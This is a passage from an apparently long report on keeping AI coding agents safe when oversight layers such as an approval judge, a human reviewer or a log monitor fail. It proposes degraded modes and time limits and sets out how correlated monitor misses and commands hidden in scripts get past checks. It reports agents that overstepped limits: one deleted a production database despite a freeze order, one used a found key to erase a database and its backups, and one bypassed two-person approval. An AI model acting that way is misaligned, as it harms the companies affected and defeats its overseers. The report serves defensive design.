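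Attention is a problem as well as speed. At one request a minute, she reaches her fiftieth prompt in 50 minutes. In Anthropic's study, people who had seen at least 50 prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Unlike her, the testers were coding at the same time, but her attention could still easily lapse during an outage that lasts a morning.

### Reducing the load on reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose several changes for developers and employers, including some that make people think before they approve. A reviewer might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption her approval rests on. This *friction* is sensible when the agent asks to delete a production table. If the company applied it to all 72 requests an hour, it would lengthen the queue and encourage her to give stock answers.

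*Batch review* adds less work. The agent completes a logical unit of work, and a person then reviews all the changes together. Ten related edits are easier to understand as a group than as ten separate prompts, and the reviewer can notice edits that would be dangerous in combination. Like other after-the-fact oversight, it suits only work that an engineer can undo.

OpenAI lets people approve a type of action for the rest of a session, which reduces prompts further. But the reviewer then doesn't check later actions of that type, even those more dangerous than the first. These approvals are safest when they cover a narrow set of commands, such as running one project's tests.

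Other proposals change who does the reviewing and for how long. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and split long shifts. They can also assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from the result. With most coding agents, the engineer who benefits is also the reviewer, so each refusal delays her own work. The paper also suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or get more training. This would give attention tests a practical use, but the paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who fear this may start looking for planted errors and miss real ones.

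The paper recommends combining several of these methods but does not test how well the combination would work for coding agents. Anthropic's figures suggest a limit to what rotating reviewers can achieve. If replacing each reviewer before the fiftieth prompt kept the catch rate at 17% instead of 5%, reviewers would catch more than three times as many dangerous commands, but 83% would still get through.

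A company that falls back on people should therefore also reduce the number of requests. While the judge is down, agents can keep working inside the sandbox and postpone requests that aren't urgent. If half of the 72 hourly requests can wait, the other 36 will spend an average of about a minute and a half in the engineer's queue. When the judge is working again, it can review the postponed requests far faster than the engineer could, and it should check each one against the current state of the project.

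## Matching an agent's permissions to the oversight that remains

While the judge is down, some of an agent's requests can wait and others can safely go ahead. A company should decide which are which before an outage, much as American railways set speed limits in advance for trains that lose their automatic protection. That requires a rule assigning a set of permissions to each combination of working oversight layers.

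### Losing a layer never adds permissions

Let S be the set of layers that are working and A(S) the agent's permission set when only those layers work. The basic requirement is:

If S′ ⊆ S, then A(S′) ⊆ A(S).

An agent that loses a layer of oversight should not gain permissions. Claude Code can violate this principle by restoring broad allow rules when it falls back from auto mode to Manual mode.

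The requirement doesn't settle every case. If a company replaces its judge with a human approver, neither the old set of oversight layers nor the new one contains the other. To compare the two sets, the company has to know how many dangerous actions each lets through.

Research on distributed programs produced an earlier, formal version of this idea. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) defined a program's correct behaviour separately for each set of constraints it can still satisfy. For example, a program might normally hand out the oldest item in a queue, but hand out the oldest unlocked item when another process has locked the first. They called the resulting collection of definitions a *relaxation lattice*. A lattice is an ordering that can include pairs, like the judge and the human, in which neither ranks above the other.

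When an agent loses a layer of oversight, it should be able to do less. In Herlihy and Wing's relaxation lattice, by contrast, a program's specification permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated" when the program loses a constraint. The two are compatible because losing a layer makes more bad outcomes possible for each action, and the company compensates by permitting fewer actions.

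### A test for each class of action

The company first groups the agent's possible actions into classes, such as edits to project files or changes to a production database. It then permits a class if

d × h × m(S) ≤ t.

- d is the share of proposed actions in the class that are dangerous.
- h is the average harm if a dangerous one runs.
- m(S) is the miss rate of the working layers together.
- t is the tolerance, the average harm per action that the company accepts.

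If every layer can block an action by itself, this test meets the basic requirement. Any action that gets past a set of layers also gets past any subset of those layers, so removing a layer can't lower m(S). This reasoning fails if one layer can overrule another, for example if an engineer can approve an action that the judge has blocked.

Some engineers already do this informally. One at Gusto told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he saves against the likely mistakes and how catastrophic they would be. Others set limits by type of action. Engineers at Nuro use deny rules to block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it, and a manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

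Suppose the company measures harm in hours of repair work. A bad change to the project's own code takes 10 hours to repair, a ruined test database shared by several teams takes 100, and a lost production database takes 1,000. One proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the company tolerates 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds, of harm per action. The table uses the miss rates from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

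| Harm | Judge and human (10.4%) | Judge only (11.0%) | Human only (86.4%) | Neither (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.0001: permit | 0.0001: permit | 0.0009: permit | 0.0010: permit |
| 100 hours | 0.0010: permit | 0.0011: permit | 0.0086: refuse | 0.0100: refuse |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0104: refuse | 0.0110: refuse | 0.0864: refuse | 0.1000: refuse |

The agent may take 10-hour actions while either layer is working, but 100-hour actions only while the judge is working. If the judge fails, having a person approve each command isn't enough to allow 100-hour actions. The person would have to catch at least half of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 13.6%.

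Better prompts might narrow that gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

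These two layers never justify a 1,000-hour action, even when both work, because their joint miss rate would have to be 5% or less. Reducing the harm is usually easier than reaching that rate. With a tested backup that cuts recovery to 100 hours, the same deletion falls into the middle class, and the agent can make it while the judge is working. Otherwise, an engineer should do the job. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer who reads one such command a week may well do better than testers clicking through dozens, but the company would need evidence before relying on that.

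Other tests of Claude Code's judge lead to the same decisions. Apollo Research measured a miss rate of 12% before Anthropic improved the judge and 7% afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 17% for real cases in which an agent had overstepped. All three figures are between 5%, the limit for the 1,000-hour class, and 50%, the limit for the 100-hour class. But the 4% that Trębacz and colleagues measured for Codex's reviewer on one set of cases would open the 1,000-hour class, so it matters which test a company relies on.

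### Dangers hidden in scripts

Using one miss rate for every class is a simplification. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In a project with different build instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history, so a judge that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

They tested six existing approval systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, on two sets of tasks. In the first set, the dangers included planted instructions and mistakes by the agent, and 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. In the second set, an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with harmful code inside it, and 35.3% to 94.1% ended in harm. Because an agent sometimes avoids the danger without being blocked, these aren't exact miss rates, but they suggest that some systems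 miss more than half of the dangers hidden in scripts. If so, the company should treat commands that run unfamiliar scripts as a separate class and assume a higher miss rate for them.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command there and has a model assess the effects. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the snapshot. The harm rates fell to 6.7% and 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. Restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has left the machine, so Caper also turns off outside network access.

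### Why miss rates do not multiply

The judge and the human missed the same 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives a lower estimate of 11.0% × 86.4% = 9.5%, or about 100 commands.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the full formula. If the separate miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the joint rate is

m₁₂ = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)],

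where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If ρ is zero, the second term disappears and multiplying is correct. If ρ is positive, the layers tend to miss the same actions. The joint rate can never exceed the miss rate of the better layer.

For the judge and the human, ρ is about 0.09. Multiplying their miss rates causes only a small error here because the human misses so much that the product is already close to 11.0%, the highest the joint rate could be. The error can be far larger when both layers are good. Gorbett and colleagues describe two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail 0.5% of the time, but if the first checker makes all of the second's errors, both fail 5% of the time.

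Suppose the company adds a second judge that also misses 11% of dangerous actions, in the hope of permitting the 1,000-hour class.

| Correlation between the judges' misses | Joint miss rate | Expected harm per action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.0012 | Permit |
| 0.26 | 3.8% | 0.0038 | Permit |
| 0.39 | 5.03% | 0.00503 | Refuse |
| 1 | 11.0% | 0.0110 | Refuse |

A company that multiplied would conclude it had four times the protection it needed. The two middle correlations come from studies of language models on other tasks, and the correct decision is different for each.

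Monitors can miss the same problem because of a common-cause failure, as when two judges read the same shortened transcript. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) therefore recommends that a company count the independent sources of information its monitors use, rather than the monitors that approve.

Judges can also share blind spots because their models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one dataset, two models built on related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, while random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, so a company that upgrades both judges may gain less than their separate test scores suggest.

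Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. With k judges and an average correlation r, the number of effectively independent votes is

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r],

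which for nine judges is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If every judge can block an action, these unanimous errors are the ones that get through.

Measuring the correlation between each pair doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If judges of agents' commands all missed the same 5.2% of cases, adding more of them could not bring the joint miss rate below the 5% limit for the 1,000-hour class.

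Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing judges from different developers, and each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. They tested 15 models on claims with known answers, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

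None of these studies tested judges of a coding agent's commands, so they can't supply the correlation for such judges. Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, comes closer, having tested safety monitors that check users' requests to a chatbot. Fifteen of 21 pairs of monitors missed harmful requests together more often than expected by chance. The monitors were also weakest on the requests that the chatbot was willing to answer. Likewise, a judge's miss rate on obviously terrible commands may be a poor guide to its miss rate on the commands an agent would really propose.

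The company can measure the joint miss rate directly by planting test commands, having every layer check each one, and counting those that all the layers miss. The tests should include dangerous commands that the company's own agents have proposed. Until the company has enough results, it is safer to assume that two similar judges together work no better than the stronger one alone.

### When the log monitor fails

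The formula omits the log monitor because it checks actions only after they have run. Losing the monitor doesn't make the next action more likely to cause harm, but the company may take hours to discover any harm, and the agent may repeat the mistake or build on it in the meantime. The company should therefore limit how much unreviewed work the agent can accumulate and block irreversible actions.

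The company bars irreversible actions while the monitor is down because it then has less reason to trust the miss rate in its formula, and a wrong miss rate would do the most harm with these actions. A working monitor couldn't reverse them either, but it might prevent a second one, and it might reveal that the judge has begun to approve things it shouldn't.

A company can base its limit on unreviewed work on the monitor's capacity. Suppose it wants the monitor to clear its backlog within an hour of returning. The monitor can review 6,000 actions an hour, and the agents take 1,000. That leaves 5,000 an hour for the backlog, so the agents should stop after five hours without review, when they have taken 5,000 actions. The company must also complete the review before its backups expire, because some of the work can't be reversed after that.

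The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, offers a precedent in its section on audit logging failures, which CSF Tools reproduces as *AU-5*. One optional control requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions when logging fails, unless another way of logging exists. Another rejects or delays network traffic above a limit that reflects the storage available for logs, much like a cap on unreviewed work. According to NIST's commentary on an earlier edition, available from STIG Viewer, a full shutdown may be excessive when it would stop an organisation's core work.

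Losing the logs is worse than losing the monitor that reads them. If the monitor fails but the database and the agent keep writing their logs, someone can review the work later. If the logs stop too, the agent should pause.

### Five degraded modes

When all four layers are working, the coding agent may take 10-hour and 100-hour actions, but only engineers may take 1,000-hour actions. The table shows what happens when layers fail.

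| Mode | Layers lost | What the agent may do | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Log monitor | 10-hour and 100-hour actions that an engineer can undo, up to 5,000 unreviewed actions | A counter stops the agents at the cap, and they have no access to email or payments |
| Unattended | Human approver | 10-hour and 100-hour actions that the judge approves, but no task it couldn't safely abandon | The software holds requests that need a person |
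| Contained | Judge, with or without the human approver | 10-hour actions | The agent works in a sandbox without production passwords, and can reach only approved package servers |
| Draft | Judge and log monitor, with or without the human approver | 10-hour actions on a separate copy of the project, up to 5,000 unreviewed actions | The copy has no network connection |
| Pause | Any other combination | Nothing new | The software runs a stopping script that an engineer approved beforehand, then withdraws the agent's access |

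The "human only" and "neither" columns of the worked table contain the same permit-or-refuse decisions, so the contained mode is the same with or without the human approver. A person is still useful for stopping the agent and cleaning up afterwards.

If the judge goes down during batch 61 of the well-planned customer migration, the software can switch the agent to the contained mode and withdraw its database password immediately. In the badly planned version, withdrawing the password mid-batch could leave the batch half moved, so the software should let the agent finish the batch first.

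Normal operation and the first four modes cover seven of the 16 combinations of working and failed layers. The other nine lead to a pause, including all eight in which the company can't load its deny rules. In the ninth, the human approver and the log monitor have both failed while the judge still works. By the basic requirement, the agent could then have at most the permissions shared by the reversible and unattended modes. Even those may be too many, because two losses that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together, as they were in the Zurich control centre. The company could add a mode for this combination after studying it.

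It also needs a default for unanticipated failures. For the coding agent, that default is the pause. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, point out that designers of fault-tolerant systems usually assume a limit on how many parts fail at once, and that real failures sometimes exceed it. They argue that designers should also specify some meaningful behaviour for when that happens.

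### Enforcing the limits outside the model

The software that runs the agent's commands should enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 reported incidents with AI agents. In one, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to freeze all changes, and it deleted the production database anyway. The paper concludes that a prohibition in an agent's prompt isn't a boundary, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions.

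Limiting an agent's permissions also requires limiting the passwords and access keys it can use. In another incident, a coding agent running on the tool Cursor found a key issued for managing web domains. The key also gave control over production, and the agent used it to delete a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. A mode that bars database deletions has to remove every key that makes them possible, including those the agent could find in a file.

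*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, recommends separate software that intercepts each action before it reaches a payment system, database or customer. If a required condition is not met, the software can hold the action, narrow it, pass it to a person or refuse it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, expressed a similar preference in response to the March 2026 launch of auto mode. He trusts fixed limits on files and network connections far more than protections that rely on AI, whose decisions can vary.

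Every agent must also use the same version of the table of modes. Otherwise, half of the company's agents might enter the contained mode while the rest follow last month's table. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, recommends keeping versioned settings in one central place and using combined alarms to start the degraded mode automatically. The guidance is mostly about slow or overloaded agents, but both recommendations also suit failures of oversight.

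### Failures at low and high autonomy

A company may doubt that degraded modes will make its agents safer, because Wang and colleagues warn that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure without necessarily preventing it. They sorted the 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its task or an error going unnoticed. In 453 incidents, which they classed as low autonomy, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy.

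The finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because the categories are broad. The one for exceeding a task includes both an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photo and an agent that bought eggs when a journalist had asked only where to find cheap ones. Wang and colleagues call the overlap "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents", and they draw no conclusions from the incident counts. The incidents also come from public reports, so they can't show how often either level of autonomy leads to harm.

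The study classifies incidents by how closely a person was involved, not by how much the agent was permitted to do. The contained mode, by contrast, removes the agent's access to production whether or not anyone is watching. Wang and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, which let people limit what an agent can do, stop it and undo its work.

The objection is much stronger against a fallback that only adds approval prompts, because an agent may skip an approval step or people may approve everything. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Adding a human approver also doesn't restore any class in the worked example.

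An incident with the coding agent Lovable shows a gap in the mode table. Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 applications shipped with the fault. Writing such code in a sandbox is a 10-hour action only if someone finds the fault before release. The company should therefore hold back any code an agent writes in the contained or draft mode until the judge has returned and an engineer has tested the code.

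### If danger or harm is ten times higher

Another objection is that the company doesn't know d or h, so the formula only makes guesses look precise. If either figure is ten times higher than the company assumed, the decisions change as follows.

| Assumed harm | Layers needed under the original estimates | Layers needed if danger or harm is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | None | Judge |
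| 100 hours | Judge | Not permitted, even with judge and human |
| 1,000 hours | Not permitted, even with judge and human | Not permitted, even with judge and human |

Each class moves into the position of the next one up. The contained mode would then be too permissive, because it lets the agent take 10-hour actions without the judge. If danger and harm were both ten times higher, 10-hour actions would fail the test even with both layers working, at 0.0104 hours, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.005.

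An error of this size is plausible. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, the automated reviewer denied seven. If all seven were dangerous, dangerous proposals were at least seven times as common as the worked example assumes. But some of the denials may have been false alarms, and most of the 10,000 actions were routine actions inside the sandbox.

The company can estimate d from its own records, but someone would have to examine about 30,000 independent actions and find no danger before the company could be reasonably confident that d was below one in 10,000 (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a model examines them, it may overlook the same dangers as the judge.

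Harm is harder to estimate because the worst cases are rare and hours of repair work don't measure a loss of privacy. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Such a scale can help sort actions into classes, but its scores shouldn't be used in the formula, because a 10 may be thousands of times as harmful as a 7.

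The formula still shows how wrong an estimate must be before a decision changes. With the judge working, the 100-hour class passes unless the product of danger and harm is more than 4.5 times the estimate. With no layers working, the 10-hour class passes unless the product is more than five times the estimate. The refusal of the 1,000-hour class has the smallest margin, since that class would pass with both the judge and the human working if the true product were a little under half the estimate. Wrongly refusing it would mostly inconvenience the company.

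A cautious company could permit a class of actions in a degraded mode only if the class still passes when the estimated rate of dangerous proposals is multiplied by ten. The 10-hour actions would then need a physical limit on their harm, such as confining the agent to an isolated copy of the project. An engineer can time replacing the copy. If it takes an hour, h is 1 instead of 10, and the class passes without the judge even if dangerous proposals are ten times as common as the company thought.

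## Time limits, repair and return to normal operation

While its judge is down, a coding agent in the contained mode takes only actions whose expected harm the company can tolerate. Each action still carries more risk than usual, and the extra risk adds up the longer the agent stays in that mode. A fallback that works tolerably also makes the repair less urgent. In Zurich, leaving one controller alone at night had been routine for years before the collision. Aviation and nuclear power deal with both problems by limiting how long a plane or plant can operate with each piece of equipment out of service.

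### Aircraft with broken equipment

An airline may fly an aircraft with a broken item if the item is on the airline's *minimum equipment list*, which the airline develops from a master list for that type of aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the example of a landing light, which an aircraft might not need if it won't fly at night. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work. The list allows flights with a broken item only for a "limited, defined period", and each item belongs to a repair category.

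| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, sometimes as a number of flights or flight hours |
| B | 3 consecutive days |
| C | 10 consecutive days |
| D | 120 consecutive days |

The count starts the day after someone records the fault, as Bentley (2017) explains in a guide for a training company. If a crew records a category B fault on Monday, the airline has until the end of Thursday to repair it. The Federal Aviation Administration has one procedure for extending a limit once and another for further extensions.

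### Completion times at nuclear plants

The technical specifications in an American reactor's licence set out the minimum safety equipment it needs to operate. When some of that equipment fails, the plant usually has a fixed *completion time* to restore it. If the plant misses that deadline, it must shut down or take another specified action.

Vistra's *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications* (2026) reproduces many of the limits at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. After an accident, two sets of equipment, called trains, can spray water inside the containment building, and two more can cool its air.

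| Trains out of order | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| One spray train | 7 days |
| One cooling train | 7 days |
| One spray train and one cooling train | 72 hours to restore either |
| Both cooling trains | 72 hours to restore one |
| Both spray trains, or any three trains | None, and the general shutdown rule applies immediately |

A plant that misses one of these deadlines has six hours to reach hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped. It must then reach cold shutdown within 36 hours of the deadline, or 84 hours if only a spray train has failed. The time allowed depends on which trains have failed as well as how many, and there is none if both spray trains fail.

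Vistra has asked to use *risk-informed completion times* for some equipment, which would let it calculate a longer time limit from the plant's condition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving such requests, caps the calculated time at 30 days. If something else fails in the meantime, plant staff must recalculate within 12 hours or the ordinary completion time, whichever is shorter. They can't use a calculated time once the system has lost its safety function.

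The template also covers common-cause failures. If staff have not established by the end of the ordinary completion time whether an unexpected failure also affects other equipment, they must either include the higher chance of a shared fault in their calculation or take extra steps to protect the equipment that still works.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the extra probability of an accident during each outage. In its 2011 guide to changing completion times, it calculates this as the rate of core damage with the equipment out of service, minus the normal rate, multiplied by the length of the outage. The commission considers the increase small if it is below one in a million for core damage and one in ten million for a large early release of radioactivity. For a one-time change, the limits are ten times higher if the plant takes effective measures to reduce the risk. Risk-informed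 completion times are based on limits from the same industry guideline.

Under the guide, these figures are approximate, and engineers should weigh them with other considerations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) has since replaced the 2011 edition.

### The permitted-time formula

The same calculation gives a time limit for any missing protection. Let ΔR be the extra risk per hour while the layer is missing, and B the most extra risk that the operator will accept in one outage. If ΔR is constant, the extra risk after T hours is ΔR × T. Setting this equal to B gives the permitted time:

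T = B ÷ ΔR.

For example, suppose a missing pump raises a reactor's core damage rate by 5 in 100,000 per year. With a budget of one in a million, the permitted time is 0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

For the coding agents, the company can measure risk in expected hours of repair work. Suppose the agents take 1,000 actions an hour, all in the 10-hour class, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. No person can review commands that fast, so the judge is the only layer that blocks dangerous ones. It misses 11% of them, so normal operation creates an expected 1,000 × 0.0001 × 10 × 0.11 = 0.11 hours of repair work per hour. Without the judge, this rises to 1.00. If the company accepts eight extra hours of expected repair work per outage, the permitted time without the judge is 8 ÷ 0.89, or about nine hours.

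If the log monitor fails too, each dangerous action that gets through does more damage because nobody discovers it promptly, but the number that get through does not increase. Suppose the average harm rises from 10 hours to 30.

| Layers lost | Expected repair work per hour | Extra repair work per hour | Permitted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0 | No limit |
| Log monitor | 0.33 | 0.22 | 36 hours |
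| Judge | 1.00 | 0.89 | 9 hours |
| Judge and log monitor | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.8 hours |

The real limit is much shorter than the permitted time of about seven hours that would result from adding the two separate increases, for a total of 1.11 hours of extra repair work per hour. This is because more dangerous actions get through and each does more harm. A company should therefore calculate a time limit for each combination of failures instead of adding up the effects of individual failures.

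The second layer may also fail partway through an outage. If the judge has been down for four hours when the log monitor fails, the agents have already used 4 × 0.89 = 3.6 of the eight hours in the budget. With both layers down, the remaining 4.4 will last only another hour and a half. If the company started a fresh 2.8-hour clock, it would exceed the budget. A nuclear plant is allowed up to 12 hours to recalculate, which would be far too slow here, but software can do it immediately.

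While the monitor is down, the cap on unreviewed actions still applies. The agents reach it after five hours, before the 36-hour limit for losing the monitor alone. If both layers are down, the 2.8-hour limit comes first.

These time limits depend on the company's estimates. If dangerous actions are ten times as common as the company thinks, the judge's limit falls from nine hours to 54 minutes. The budget is also a judgement about how much harm is worth accepting to keep the work going. Because the budget applies to each outage separately, a company whose judge fails 50 times a year could accept 400 hours of expected repair work without ever missing a deadline. The company therefore needs a yearly budget as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly looks at changes in a plant's overall risk because, it notes, technical specifications don't usually restrict how often the plant uses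 a completion time.

Stopping carries risks too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that a plant compare the risks of shutting down and continuing, particularly if the broken equipment is needed for the shutdown. If both risks are too high, it advises looking for ways to reduce them before extending the deadline. An AI agent could reduce them by restoring a backup or moving the work to an isolated copy. The agent also needs time to stop safely, so it should stop taking new tasks shortly before the deadline, finish its current batch and run the stopping script.

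### Who may restore normal operation, and after what test

Software should be able to tighten an agent's limits by itself, because a delay is dangerous, but loosening them should sometimes require a person's approval. If the judge was unreachable for a minute and nobody has changed its model or settings, the software can reasonably restore normal operation once the judge passes a test. After a longer outage, a repair or a change of settings, someone responsible for the oversight should authorise the return. This shouldn't be the engineer whose work is waiting, who has a reason to accept a doubtful result.

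The return test should use planted dangerous commands, because a faulty replacement can still start up normally, as the standby computer in Hong Kong's test collision did.

The test needs enough commands to reveal a moderate rise in the miss rate. Suppose the company plants 100 independent commands and accepts the judge if it misses no more than 16. A judge with its usual 11% miss rate will pass about 95% of the time, while one whose miss rate has doubled to 22% will pass about 9% of the time. The company can lower the chance of accepting the worse judge by using more commands. It should also include some that resemble the original fault, such as a forbidden push after the software has shortened the conversation.

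Testing can introduce faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists mistakes in restoring equipment after a test among the drawbacks of testing, along with wear and the time the equipment spends out of service. An engineer testing the judge might leave the software pointing at a decoy database or leave a temporary allow rule in place. The last step of a test should therefore be to compare the live settings with the approved ones.

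### Reviewing the work done in the meantime

After nine hours without the judge, the agents will have taken about 9,000 unchecked actions. The restored judge can review them, but most of its warnings will be wrong. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured, it would flag about 36 harmless actions, while in the worked example fewer than one action among the 9,000 is expected to be dangerous. An engineer can manage to read the roughly 37 flagged actions. If a dozen turn out to be dangerous, the company's estimate was too low, and the permitted time for the next outage should be shorter.

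The agents can begin new work before this review ends, provided that it doesn't build on unreviewed code. In the draft mode, the log monitor also has to read the backlog. After 2.8 hours, the backlog is about 2,800 actions, which the monitor can clear in a little over half an hour with its spare capacity of 5,000 actions an hour.

The review should also cover what people did during the outage. An engineer may have approved a type of command for the rest of a session or copied a production password to finish an urgent job. These changes remain after the judge returns, so someone has to find and reverse them.

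### A monitor that keeps failing and recovering

A log monitor with an unreliable connection might repeatedly work for five minutes and then fail for one. If the agents changed mode at every failure and recovery, they would switch 20 times an hour. Each switch withdraws or restores passwords and may interrupt a task. Engineers would also soon start ignoring the alerts.

The Federal Aviation Administration counts an item as inoperative if it is "not consistently functioning normally" within its approved limits. A company can apply this principle by making a degraded mode easy to enter and hard to leave. For example, three missed heartbeats could trigger the mode, while leaving it would require 30 minutes without a missed heartbeat and a successful test. A monitor that flickers on and off would then cause one switch instead of 20 an hour. However, a single one-minute failure would restrict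 the agents for at least half an hour. After a third failure in a day, the software could keep the restrictions until a person finds the cause.

The permitted-time clock must not restart whenever the monitor briefly recovers. Davis-Besse's rules include a similar example, in which a plant must restore a broken subsystem within 72 hours and confirm every eight hours that the subsystem is isolated. If staff miss a check, the plant must start preparing to shut down. They can cancel the shutdown by doing the check late, but the 72 hours still run from the original failure. The agents' clock should stop only when the monitor has passed its return test.

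### Planned outages on American railways

A company also has to switch off oversight layers on purpose, for instance to upgrade the judge. American railroads do the same with positive train control (PTC). As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations prohibited anyone from interfering with the normal operation of a safety-critical PTC system, "in testing or otherwise", without first providing for the safe movement of the trains and the safety of the track workers who depend on it.

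Until the end of 2022, the regulation let railroads temporarily disable positive train control (PTC) for repairs or maintenance if their approved safety plans allowed it. Railroads had to give the regulator seven days' notice, make reasonable efforts to choose the times of least risk, and restore the system without undue delay. These provisions have expired, though they still appear in the published text. A railroad that wants to keep trains running during a planned outage now needs approval beforehand.

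In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a stricter version of the scheduling duty as part of this approval process. A railroad would have to:

- explain why the work requires an outage.
- show that the place and time pose the least risk.
- justify the duration as the minimum needed for the work, testing and return to service.
- describe how it will prevent each kind of accident that PTC normally prevents.
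- confirm that dispatchers, crews and track workers will know about the outage.

The 45-day period for a decision would begin only once the application was complete. Some railroads already avoid needing approval by stopping all trains during the work or by doing the work when no trains are due to run, and the agency commended them for this.

By July 2026, the agency had apparently neither adopted the proposal nor withdrawn it.

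The company can follow the proposal's logic without waiting for a regulator. If it can upgrade the judge on a Sunday morning with every agent paused, it doesn't need a degraded mode. If the agents must keep working, engineers should calculate the permitted time before they start. They can also apply the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's suggestions for planned maintenance, which are to test the backup before taking the main equipment out of service and to avoid working on both at once. In Zurich, nobody told the controller everything the planned upgrade would switch off, so the notice to engineers should list each protection they will lose.

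### Drills

AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance for companies running AI agents, recommends setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure and checking it in regular exercises. It warns that companies often test the recovery of each component but never several together, so they don't discover failures that spread between components until a real incident. It also warns against storing emergency instructions on the systems that might fail. The software company could keep its table of modes, stopping script and contact list somewhere that engineers can reach without the agents or the judge.

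A drill should cover the return to normal as well as the failure. The organisers could turn off the judge in a test environment, then bring it back an hour later with a hidden fault that makes it approve every push. If the staff restore full permissions, either the return test is too weak or they skipped it. The organisers can also compare how long the repair took with the time limit. If a repair usually takes 12 hours and the limit is nine, the company needs a standby judge, a faster repair or a plan for the agents to stop.

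### Deadlines and premature repairs

A strict deadline may tempt staff to declare a repair finished before it is. Eight and a half hours into an outage, an engineer has a strong reason to mark the judge as restored if doing so avoids stopping 200 agents. This could be worse than having no deadline, because the agents would regain full permissions while the judge was still faulty.

The unions that the Federal Railroad Administration consulted had the opposite worry, that letting trains run without PTC would delay repairs. Both concerns are reasonable. A company with no deadline can put off the repair indefinitely, but if missing a single deadline stops everything, admitting that the repair is unfinished would cost the company a lot of money.

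The agency's proposed two-stage limit for unplanned outages, which required restricted speed only after 24 hours, was a compromise between the two. Two commuter railroads said their recent outages had lasted about two hours, so most repairs would finish well before the stricter limit applied. The proposal would also have let the agency refuse this flexibility to a railroad with recurring failures, which discourages quick fixes that don't last.

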